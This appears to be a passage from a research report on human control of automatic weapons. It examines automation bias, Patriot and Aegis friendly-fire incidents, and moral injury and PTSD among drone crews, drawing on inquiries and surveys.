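The evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, with colleagues, had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link afterwards, and it may only mean that careful pilots both feel accountable and check more. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, students who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors. Perhaps professional pilots already felt responsible enough that a further demand added little.

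An article for the Australian Army Research Centre reports a related worry, that soldiers who can blame a machine when things go wrong will take less care to prevent it. Skitka's correlation between offloading responsibility and making errors is consistent with this but does not show which causes which. For a career structure, this implies that a signed statement of responsibility is probably less useful than a posting in which operators come to see the machine's mistakes as partly their own.

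When they explained their decisions, the pilots also tended to remember cues that had not been there. Superiors who want to hold operators accountable therefore cannot rely on what the operators recall having checked. They need a recording of what was on the screen and what the operator opened or enlarged. Instructors could use the same recording to see which operators approve attacks without looking.

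Time to check matters most when the operator's picture is poor. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants had seven seconds instead of ten and could see less of the aircraft. They changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. Both conditions changed together, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the shorter time.

The order in which operators see things may matter as well. The cadets recorded their own answer before they saw any advice, and followed wrong advice in only about 8 per cent of the rounds where they received it. Skitka's students, who saw the aid's directive first, followed 65 per cent of the wrong ones. But the studies also differed in other ways. The students were juggling several tasks, and their aid was usually right, whereas the cadets' advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and her co-authors cite earlier research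 showing that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. A service could still easily test the effect of order by having the display withhold its recommendation until the operator has recorded a reading. A drone crew watching a house can spare the few seconds this takes, but a missile battery crew cannot.

In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, even though both members were responsible for watching the instruments. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, which imitated a co-pilot's other work and left less attention for the instruments.

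Pairs may also check each other less when a machine is involved. According to a Modern War Institute article, flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews using a paper checklist, and talked less before deciding. A second person adds little control if both accept the same recommendation without discussing it.

None of these experiments paired a novice with a veteran. Mixed crews would make sense if novices are more likely to follow wrong advice and veterans are more likely to miss what the machine leaves out. Each could catch the other's typical error, provided they read the picture separately before comparing notes. The junior operator should report first, because a sergeant who has just heard the captain's answer may defer to the captain as readily as to the machine.

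## Patriot and Aegis crews compared

Since the 1980s, air-defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves, and military inquiries have published findings on some of the crews' worst mistakes. These findings concern real decisions to fire, which the surveys of drone crews do not cover. But the cases are few, and nearly all are mistakes. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis make the best comparison, because both can fire automatically but the services prepare their crews differently.

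### How a Patriot battery engages a target

Two soldiers supervise a Patriot battery from a cabin on a truck. The tactical control officer, who may be a lieutenant, sits beside an enlisted assistant, and each watches a radar screen. When the radar detects an object, the computer uses its flight path and other characteristics to classify it as a type of threat or aircraft, such as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew considers other information, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and applies the rules of engagement.

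A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. But John Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence what the computer engages. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

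Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews turned to that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time to operate any other way. They came home confident in it, despite anecdotal reports that it had nearly shot down friendly aircraft.

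### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The battery's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The soldiers checked for an IFF reply, got none and had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

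The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, lists faults in both the aircraft and the Patriot battery. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types found worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through another battery. The Patriot crew knew little about the airspace beyond what its own radar showed.

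The inquiry also blamed training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew was fully trained, but on generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained, and both descriptions can be true, since a crew can pass every required course and still have almost no experience. These operators would probably have held a valid certificate under the rules that now govern autonomous weapons.

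### The F/A-18

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Each group's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch.

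*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives more detail, partly from unnamed sources. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown. The display showed a missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

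Hawley instead attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars and concludes that there was no missile. The interceptor searched for one, found the F/A-18 and hit it. Hawley also thinks that nobody meant to fire. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that they could check a target again before firing. When the tactical director at the command centre ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, the batteries automatically fired from the first available launcher.

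If Central Command was right, the operators needed practice in checking a convincing track, and they needed to know that several screens showing the same missile may all have the same fault, so their agreement is weak confirmation. If Hawley was right, the director needed to know which mode the batteries were in, and practice with doubtful targets would not have helped. The battalion's data recorders might have settled the matter, but they were not working. The accounts also differ on blame. Central Command announced no disciplinary action, while Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director. He thought it unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

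Riggs describes two decisions to hold fire that are as informative as the shootdown. A battery about 100 miles further back saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's flight change to a missile, and received orders to launch. Its officers had more time, so they examined the flight data and did not fire, which protected the aircraft. The next day, the battery that had killed White saw 15 missile symbols at once and lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the display and held fire. Their careers and formal training had not changed overnight, so their recent experience of the weapon's failure probably protected several other aircraft.

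Crews could have had some of that experience earlier. They had seen false missile tracks in Kuwait for weeks before the invasion. A battery in Jordan had seen them too, but according to an internal Army report, nobody had passed on the warning from Jordan. The manufacturer's trainer in Kuwait could not reproduce the false tracks for practice.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful. By the measures used here, the crews accepted every correct recommendation to engage a ballistic missile.

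The number of wrong recommendations the crews rejected is unknown. If the computer had mistaken only one flight in 1,000 for a missile, crews would have seen 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so 82 per cent of the warnings would have been wrong. Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks. If there had been 200 and crews had fired on two, they would have rejected 99 per cent. Some of those tracks probably vanished before anyone had to decide, so the true figure would be lower. When the sky is crowded enough, crews can reject nearly all false targets and still kill three airmen in a month.

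The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training, as well as better IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor would have protected the Tornado regardless of whether its IFF worked or how experienced the battery's crew was.

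### Hawley's case against the Army

Hawley thinks the shootdowns were predictable. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode, and after the war a senior member of the investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army had instead used less experienced crews, given them less training, and expected them to trust the system without question.

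Training for Patriot crews was mainly meant to certify them to join their unit's rota. Instructors judged them on drills, and the Army's own board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on rote procedure over critical thinking. Hawley argues that this made operators "brittle" in the same way as the software, because both could handle only situations that someone had foreseen. The Army's normal personnel practices then moved operators off the console before they became proficient. Hawley calls an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". A battery with such a crew would count as supervised on paper but have no effective human control after activation.

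A 2003 Army briefing supports part of this. It found that tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

The weak point in Hawley's case is his claim about rotation. He draws on long experience but does not compare crews who had spent years at the console with crews who had just arrived. He also blames design, writing that the Pentagon tests most systems thoroughly only when they are nearly finished, with little time or money left to change how people and software work together.

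*Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, attributes both the Patriot shootdowns and the loss of the Iranian airliner discussed below to the way armed forces buy and develop software. If he is right, better careers for operators would leave the underlying problem in place. The Tornado shootdown suggests that software and crew preparation can both contribute to the same accident. Programmers chose the overly broad missile criteria, but a crew that had practised on false alarms would have had a better chance of questioning the result in the minute available.

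### What the Army changed

The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley regards as perhaps the most important change. It added oversight to the decision to engage, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught crews to question the computer's classification. The Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire after the second shootdown and still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

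He did not think this was enough. Courses were not much longer, most of the new material was added to the old curriculum, and operators still left too soon. In tests of new Patriot software, crews continued to make mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. The recent merger of Patriot's fire-control and launcher specialties may worsen the problem he describes.

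### How Aegis crews use automatic fire

Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. Paul Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for his book *Army of None* (2018). He found that crews do not simply switch the ship to automatic. Months before a deployment, officers and senior sailors start writing rules, called doctrine statements, that govern how the computer treats each kind of track. The captain approves them. A rule can apply one of three degrees of automation, and without a rule the crew engages manually:

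- Semi-Auto: the computer prepares the shot and a person decides whether to fire.
- Auto SM: the computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before the ship fires.
- Auto-Special: the ship fires at any track that meets the rule unless a person stops it.

A captain can allow automatic fire against low-flying missiles, which give little warning, while requiring approval for anything that looks like an aircraft. A key in the control room can also block all launches. In drills that Scharre watched, the crew kept the key in the blocking position until they were ready to shoot, even with automatic fire selected.

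Writing the rules trains the Aegis sailors who do it. They have to work out in advance which friendly or civilian aircraft might match a rule, and they then go to sea with the result. Patriot crews who practised set drills had no similar training. Aegis sailors also tend to work with their equipment for longer, because those who enter its technical trades usually commit to six years. But the Navy has a rotation problem too, since it moves junior officers between ships every couple of years. Scharre's favourable impression of Aegis crews comes from instructors at a school, who should be more skilled than the average crew.

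### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the crew mistakenly shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing and sending a civilian IFF code. But an operator had picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and reported an Iranian F-14 fighter. Others then told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. He had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and firing. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to fit the data to what they feared.

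Scharre treats the Vincennes as the opposite of the Patriot cases, because its crew believed one another over the machine's accurate data, and more automation might have helped. The frigate USS Sides, a less advanced ship nearby, was tracking the same airliner, and its captain judged the plane no threat. Both captains had come up through the Navy, so its career system alone cannot explain why only one of them fired.

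The Vincennes also had a senior captain, with about two decades of service, while the officer at a Patriot console may have had two or three years. After 1988 the Navy paid for years of research into tactical decisions under stress, which led to training that taught team members to notice and correct each other's mistakes.

### When Aegis loses its advantages

Aegis crews have several advantages over Patriot crews that have little to do with careers.

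| | Patriot battery, Iraq, 2003 | Aegis cruiser |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire | Mostly all or nothing | Set separately for each kind of track |
| Radar coverage | One sector | All round the ship |
| View beyond its own radar | Sometimes only a link to battalion headquarters | Data links with other ships and aircraft |
| Friendly aircraft | About 4,500 flights for each enemy ballistic missile | Often only the carrier's own |

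On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg lost many of these advantages. After an evening defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea, it mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired at them as they came in to land. The first crew ejected safely before the missile struck. The missile aimed at the second aircraft passed one or two plane-lengths behind it.

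The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF was failing that night and the operators on watch did not know it. The ship's data link had dropped out repeatedly. The crew had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the carrier's early-warning aircraft was faulty. The IFF problem was partly a software defect that also affected other ships. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies.

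Investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on people. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology and faulted the captain most heavily. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that the IFF and data link were working. After the first report of firing, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, by which time one aircraft had been lost and the other had escaped. The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain in January 2025.

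The personnel causes have more to do with the team than with the length of anyone's career. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion across it and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. A member of the strike group's staff told investigators that joint exercises had become a lower priority, with no time to try again when something failed. The Navy responded with 15 training initiatives. Its crews had evidently not kept the habit of correcting one another, which the research after the Vincennes was meant to teach.

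The Gettysburg was one of more than 30 ships that took part in the fighting, and Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times in little over a year. The published accounts do not include the number of friendly aircraft that Aegis crews correctly spared, so they give no error rate to compare with Patriot's.

### Ukraine and the war with Iran

Ukraine's Patriot crews are a rare example of operators with a different background. In January 2023 Ukraine sent 65 soldiers to Fort Sill in Oklahoma, where they completed an accelerated course in about ten weeks. American instructors credited their speed to previous air-defence experience, much of it in combat. By that spring, Ukrainian crews were shooting down Russian ballistic missiles. This suggests that selecting experienced people can make up for a short course, at least when the task is to engage real threats quickly.

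Ukraine's experience with Patriot provides less evidence about holding fire. In August 2024 Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot during a large Russian missile and drone attack. A member of parliament alleged that a Ukrainian Patriot had shot it down, and the president dismissed the head of the air force days later. Ukraine investigated friendly fire as a possible cause but has not published a conclusive finding. If a Patriot was responsible, experienced operators made the same kind of mistake that American crews made in 2003, also in crowded airspace.

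The war with Iran has produced more friendly fire but little evidence about automation. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on the second day of the war, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The announcement does not name the weapon. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) describes a June interview on Iranian state television in which pilots who said they had flown the raid claimed that a Kuwaiti fighter jet had shot down the F-15Es because their intrusion had caused confusion. The confusion is plausible, since real enemy aircraft among friendly ones make identification harder. But the pilots had an interest in taking credit, so their account is weak evidence about what shot the aircraft down.

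Another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile attacks. The F-16's pilot ejected and was in good condition. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon then announced it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The loss of the F-16 shows that aircrew, who have no battery computer choosing targets for them, also fire on their own side by mistake. Neither this case nor the Kuwaiti one shows how well a crew supervises an automatic weapon.

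### How much personnel policy explains

The Patriot and Aegis records do not show that one service's careers produce better control than the other's. Aegis ships shot down an airliner and a friendly fighter even though the Navy gave its crews more flexible automation, better sensors and more senior commanders. Much of the danger came from the conditions in which crews had to identify aircraft. The Tornado, White's F/A-18 and the Gettysburg's two targets were all returning to a base or carrier after a mission, when friendly aircraft descend or fly towards defences that are searching for incoming missiles. IFF failed in at least two of the three incidents.

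Personnel policy better explains why nobody caught the errors. The Army had trained the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to trust the display and had not prepared it for false alarms. The Gettysburg's crew had hardly worked with the pilots it was protecting, and nobody on board effectively challenged the captain's decision. A service can change these conditions through training time and assignments, without waiting for new software.

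The evidence for keeping operators in the job longer is weaker. Hawley's argument is sensible, because a short posting leaves little chance to see a weapon fail, but none of the inquiries compared long-serving operators with new ones. Long naval service did not protect the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg from error. The officers who held fire on 3 April 2003 had been misled by their display the night before, and a service could give every crew similar experience by replaying recorded false tracks before deployment. The best reason for longer postings may be that crews who have had this training together would still be serving together when they need it.

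## Moral injury and psychological strain

Operators who stay in the job longer also watch more people die. When US Air Force psychologists surveyed drone crews, those who had spent more than two years at their station were more likely to have symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The long postings that help operators learn how a weapon fails may therefore harm some of them. It is less clear whether the harm makes them worse at supervising a weapon, because nearly all the research measures symptoms rather than decisions.

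### PTSD, burnout and moral injury

PTSD follows a traumatic event, such as seeing someone killed. For more than a month, the person relives the event, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge, badly enough to disrupt life or work. Burnout, which Ouma and colleagues measured by questionnaire, is exhaustion and cynicism that come from the job as a whole.

Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* lists guilt, shame, withdrawal from close relationships and a loss of meaning among its symptoms, and notes that it can follow from conduct the rules of engagement allow. Moral injury and PTSD can each occur without the other. For example, a drone crew that carries out a lawful strike and then sees a child among the dead could have a moral injury without PTSD.

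Surveys usually measure PTSD with a checklist of 17 symptoms, each rated from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). A high score is a warning sign, but only a clinician can diagnose PTSD. Woolley (2025) notes in *Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury* that moral injury has no agreed definition or standard screening test. Researchers often use the Moral Injury Events Scale, whose nine items cover wrongs that respondents saw, wrongs they committed and betrayals by people they trusted. The scale combines what happened with how much it troubles people, so a high score does not show how badly someone is injured.

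### Why the PTSD rates differ

The published rates for American drone crews range from under 2 to over 6 per cent.

| Group | How researchers identified PTSD | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 670 Air Force crew members, 2010 | Checklist score of 50 or more | 5 per cent |
| 1,094 Air Force crew members, 2012 | Checklist score of 50 or more | 1.57 per cent |
| 1,084 Air Force crew members, apparently in the same 2012 survey | Required pattern of symptoms on the checklist | 4.34 per cent |
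| 715 Air Force crew members who had witnessed a traumatic event, published 2019 | Required pattern of symptoms on a newer checklist | 6.15 per cent |
| 2,856 Army drone operators, 2012–2014 | Diagnosis in medical records | 3.26 per cent |

The scoring method alone nearly triples the 2012 rate. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) counted anyone with at least one symptom of reliving the event, three of avoidance and two of being on edge, all at least moderate. Someone with only those six symptoms, each rated 3, would score 29. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) required a score of 50, so it would not have counted that person.

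By the stricter method, the rate fell from 5 per cent in 2010 to 1.57 per cent in 2012, and the share of crew members with high general distress fell from about 20 to about 11 per cent. Differences between the two surveys, rather than an easier job, may explain these declines. The share of respondents who had been at their station for more than two years fell from 64 per cent in 2010 to 42 per cent in 2012, so the later survey included more newcomers, who had had less time to develop symptoms. Researchers also handed out paper forms in person in 2010 but used an online questionnaire in 2012.

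Only 49 per cent of crews answered the 2012 survey, and 27 per cent did in Air Force Special Operations Command. If those who did not answer had symptoms twice as often, the true rate would be about 6.6 per cent rather than 4.34 per cent. It could also be lower, if distressed crew members were more likely to respond. Even the higher figure would be below the 10 to 18 per cent that Chappelle and colleagues cite for troops returning from deployment.

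*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) found that 44 of 715 people (6.15 per cent) met the symptom criteria. All 715 had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time, so this rate should be higher than the rate for all crews. The odds of having the symptoms were higher for people aged 31 to 40 and for those who worked 51 hours a week or more. The odds also rose with the number of times a crew member had watched enemy forces kill bystanders, and they were higher among those who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death, whether or not anyone had foreseen the risk to the bystanders.

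### What medical records add

Medical records include people who ignore surveys, but they capture mental health problems only when people seek help and receive a diagnosis. In an early review of such records, under 1 per cent of Air Force drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis. In Air Force records from 2003 to 2019, after adjustment for age, sex, race and number of deployments, drone pilots had a 56 per cent lower rate of mental health and behavioural diagnoses than airmen outside the flying jobs studied. Pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed had a 69 per cent lower rate. Sensor operators and other non-pilot drone crew had about the same overall rate as other airmen, but 32 per cent more PTSD diagnoses.

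Pilots pass stricter medical checks, which partly explains their low rates of diagnosed mental health disorders. They also have a strong reason to avoid a diagnosis, because it suspends them from flying until treatment succeeds and the Air Force grants a waiver, which often takes between three months and a year. Drone pilots had more diagnosed sleep disorders than other airmen, and some may have felt safer telling a doctor about poor sleep than about its cause.

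The Army's records look more reassuring. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) found that drone operators were 34 per cent less likely than comparable enlisted soldiers to receive a PTSD diagnosis, but also 35 per cent less likely to be screened for it. The study adjusted for the difference in screening, but no adjustment can recover cases missed because soldiers were not screened. Operators who were screened scored about the same as other soldiers, after adjustment. Army operators also mostly scout for ground units, so the findings are weak evidence about crews who regularly fire missiles.

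*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by Chinese military doctors, misquotes Nelson's figure as 8.2 per cent; the original paper gives 3.26 per cent. The review also reports that drone crews often do not meet the formal criteria for PTSD because they were never in danger. The current American definition is broader and includes witnessing a death and repeated exposure to disturbing details through work. Clinicians who interpret it differently will still diagnose different numbers of people.

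A low PTSD rate can also hide other harm. Air Force intelligence analysts who watched live combat video had PTSD symptoms about as often as colleagues in the same units who did not (2.5 and 2 per cent), but had more general distress.

### Measuring moral injury itself

Hardly any of this research measured moral injury. An exception is *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), in which about 375 active-duty drone personnel completed the Moral Injury Events Scale. They also reported how often they had seen 16 types of combat event on screen and how well their colleagues and leaders supported them.

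Moral injury was about twice as strongly related to what people had seen as to the support they received. Events that involved non-combatants, or that left people feeling responsible, mattered most. This is consistent with the 2019 PTSD study and with interviews of 74 crew members, in which those who had witnessed civilian casualties were almost twice as likely to report negative reactions. However, researchers connected with the Air Force's medical school produced all three studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

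The survey gives no rate of moral injury comparable to the 4.34 per cent for PTSD, because the scale has no agreed score for separating injured from uninjured people. The survey also cannot establish cause and effect, since people who feel guilty may remember more of the events that trouble them. Colon Rivera and colleagues add that those with the worst experiences may already have left, so a survey of serving crews could understate the damage. SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* reports that Congress has ordered a wider study of PTSD, moral injury, burnout and other conditions in drone crews.

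Even less is known about Ukrainian operators. Xue and colleagues cite a rate of 21.5 per cent for complex PTSD, a severe form, among Ukrainian personnel who had been in combat, but this rate is not specific to drone operators. American rates are a poor guide because Ukrainian crews work within reach of Russian weapons and do not drive home after a shift. They may experience both a front-line soldier's fear and a Reaper crew's close view of the people they kill. Dmytro Havinskyi, who attacked Russian soldiers with small Mavic drones until 2023, told Terajima (2026), in *'Never look at the face'*, that his rule was never to look at a soldier's face before the kill because "it could stick with you".

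### From strain to decisions

Havinskyi's rule is a sensible way to keep working, but it could reduce the quality of control, because a face can show that a soldier is very young, wounded or trying to surrender. A pilot steering a drone still has to watch the body he is aiming at. An operator who only approves a machine's targets can see much less by accepting a recommendation without enlarging the picture. The screen recordings that would reveal automation bias would also reveal this habit.

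Strain could also make operators slower to notice that something is wrong. Trouble sleeping and difficulty concentrating, which would probably both have this effect, were among the five symptoms drone crews reported most often in the 2012 survey. Feeling cut off from others was another of the five, and a sensor operator who has withdrawn from the rest of the crew may be less likely to question a decision by the pilot or the machine.

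Whether a strained operator will approve too much or too little is hard to predict. Someone who has become numb may let wrong attacks through, while someone who dreads another mistake may refuse right ones. A squadron with some of each could have the same average approval rate as a healthy one. A commander who tracked only that average would see nothing wrong, even though the squadron would be rejecting a smaller share of wrong recommendations and accepting a smaller share of right ones.

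Some operators avoid missions in which they might have to kill. Joseph Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown F-16s and drones, interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper crew members who had killed. Eight were uncomfortable with killing, and four of those had deliberately avoided a mission because of it. Two told their leaders, and the other two quietly changed the flying schedule so that someone else would go. The number of crew members averse to killing is probably higher, since the sample excluded anyone who refused before a first strike. Campo also learned that at least ten crew members had lost their flying duties over four years because of this aversion.

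An open refusal gives a commander a chance to find a willing replacement or to ask whether the mission is a bad one. A secret schedule change gives the commander neither chance, and it may pass the strike to a colleague who is just as troubled but feels unable to refuse. The other four who disliked killing told Campo they would still fly, out of duty or to avoid letting the squadron down.

If the operators who have seen the most strikes go wrong are the most likely to leave, a service loses the people best able to recognize a bad target. Colon Rivera and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, and testing it would require records that follow the same operators over several years.

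### Discomfort as part of judgement

The same feelings may make some operators better at stopping bad attacks. Of the interviewees Campo asked about strikes they had held back from, 22 (more than a third) described delaying or refusing one because something "did not feel right". In some of these cases, the crew thought the strike unnecessary or feared too much collateral damage, according to C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015). All 22 believed they had prevented unintended harm.

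This is one of the few pieces of evidence of drone crews stopping an attack that others wanted, but it comes from their own memories, and nobody checked whether they were right. Campo's findings also do not show whether the 22 were the people who reacted most strongly to killing.

Woolley, a Royal Air Force officer, argues that moral injury is inevitable in war and could even be desirable in a service that recruits from a society where killing is not normal. She writes that its absence from the RAF could indicate a serious cultural problem. Campo, who is more cautious, wants to prevent reactions that disrupt people's lives or never resolve, but advises against trying to eliminate every negative feeling, because such feelings are some assurance that crews take killing seriously.

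Campo's study gives good reason not to treat distress as a measure of conscience. Drone pilots who had previously flown fighters or bombers had the fewest negative reactions, and all but one had felt ready for their first strike. Nothing in the study shows that they chose targets less carefully. One interviewee from another background also reacted very little, and he had thought beforehand about taking a life and satisfied himself that the targets were valid. Human control probably depends on operators considering who might die before they decide whether to strike, which does not require them to suffer for years afterwards.

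Campo recommended talking to trainees early about killing, partly to identify those averse to it before they reach a squadron. Early screening is fair to people who would be miserable in the job, but a course that removed everyone with qualms might also remove some of the operators most willing to say no to a strike. A service could test this by giving trainees a questionnaire about killing and then a simulator exercise with false targets, and comparing the results before using either to reject anyone.

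### Would autonomy spare operators?

Operators might feel less responsible, and so suffer less, if a weapon selects and attacks targets itself. Campo's interviews give this some support. Crews could watch a large archive of strike videos, but these did not seem to trouble them as their own strikes did. High-definition pictures made no difference either, which suggests that responsibility affected crews more than the gore. If so, a supervisor who did not choose the target would be closer to a viewer of the archive.

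Unlike someone who only watches an attack, a supervisor can stop it. Failing to prevent a wrong can cause moral injury, and a supervisor who has a few seconds to veto an attack may feel guilty about an outcome he had little chance of changing. *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel* draws on a 2018 survey of 2,941 people. Among stressful deployment experiences, the strongest predictors of moral injury were feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond in a threatening situation. In *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations* (Lee, 2019), a drone sensor operator known as Simmo describes watching a prisoner's beheading at work and "being powerless to do anything about it".

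The difference between pilots and sensor operators fits this pattern. The pilot commands the aircraft and releases the weapon, while the sensor operator keeps the laser on the target. Sensor operators had higher rates of negative reaction in 14 of Campo's 15 categories, although he had expected pilots to suffer more because they carried more responsibility. Sensor operators took part in the killing but had less say in it, much like the supervisor of an autonomous weapon. They were also almost three years younger on average, so the comparison is only suggestive.

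Supervising several machines would expose each operator to more deaths, though each death might weigh less on someone who did not choose the target. Suppose one strike in 100 kills a bystander. An operator who takes part in 50 strikes has about a 40 per cent chance of being involved in at least one such death. If the operator supervises four drones and so takes part in 200 strikes, the chance is about 87 per cent.

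Both predictions could therefore be right for different weapons. An operator with enough time and information to stop a bad attack has a real choice, and may cope as well as a pilot does. One who has only seconds but must answer for the result is the most likely to suffer moral injury. An operator who does not feel responsible at all may avoid it, but may also check less carefully. In the automation experiments, students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors. All of this is inferred from drones that people steer, since nobody appears to have measured moral injury in crews who supervise autonomous weapons.

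### Care that does not end a career

Confidential help is most useful to people who fear losing their job if they ask for it. Chaplains can offer it because they do not diagnose anyone, and *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* describes them as confidential counsellors for drone crews. In January 2026 the Air Force trained chaplains and leaders to identify moral injury, according to Travis Air Force Base's *Moral injury symposium educates Air Force religious affairs teams* (2026). Chaplains cannot, however, treat PTSD or add people to a roster.

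Medical staff can do more when they work inside a unit, and the Air Force has embedded some. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Addressing Medical Concerns by Mission* reports that the main concern in some of these units was fatigue, not PTSD, and that doctors could help commanders adjust schedules. Campo thought the drone force had too few psychologists. He advised them to concentrate on crews whose missions had endangered friendly troops or harmed bystanders, and on the first strikes of sensor operators and new drone specialists.

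No published trial compares drone squadrons that have embedded psychologists with squadrons that do not. Weaker evidence comes from 2015, when the Air Force began a programme to improve life in the drone force and diagnoses of sleep disorders among drone pilots doubled. The programme may have encouraged them to seek help, but the rate rose even faster among pilots of crewed aircraft, whom it was not meant to help, so other factors probably contributed.

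The evidence is slightly better for support from colleagues. In squadrons where crews commonly spent time together after a strike, 15 per cent of Campo's interviewees had a negative emotional reaction to their first kill, compared with 36 per cent elsewhere. Only about 27 interviewees were in the sociable squadrons, so 15 per cent is about four people. Campo blamed the lack of socialising mainly on short staffing and heavy workloads, which might have caused the distress directly.

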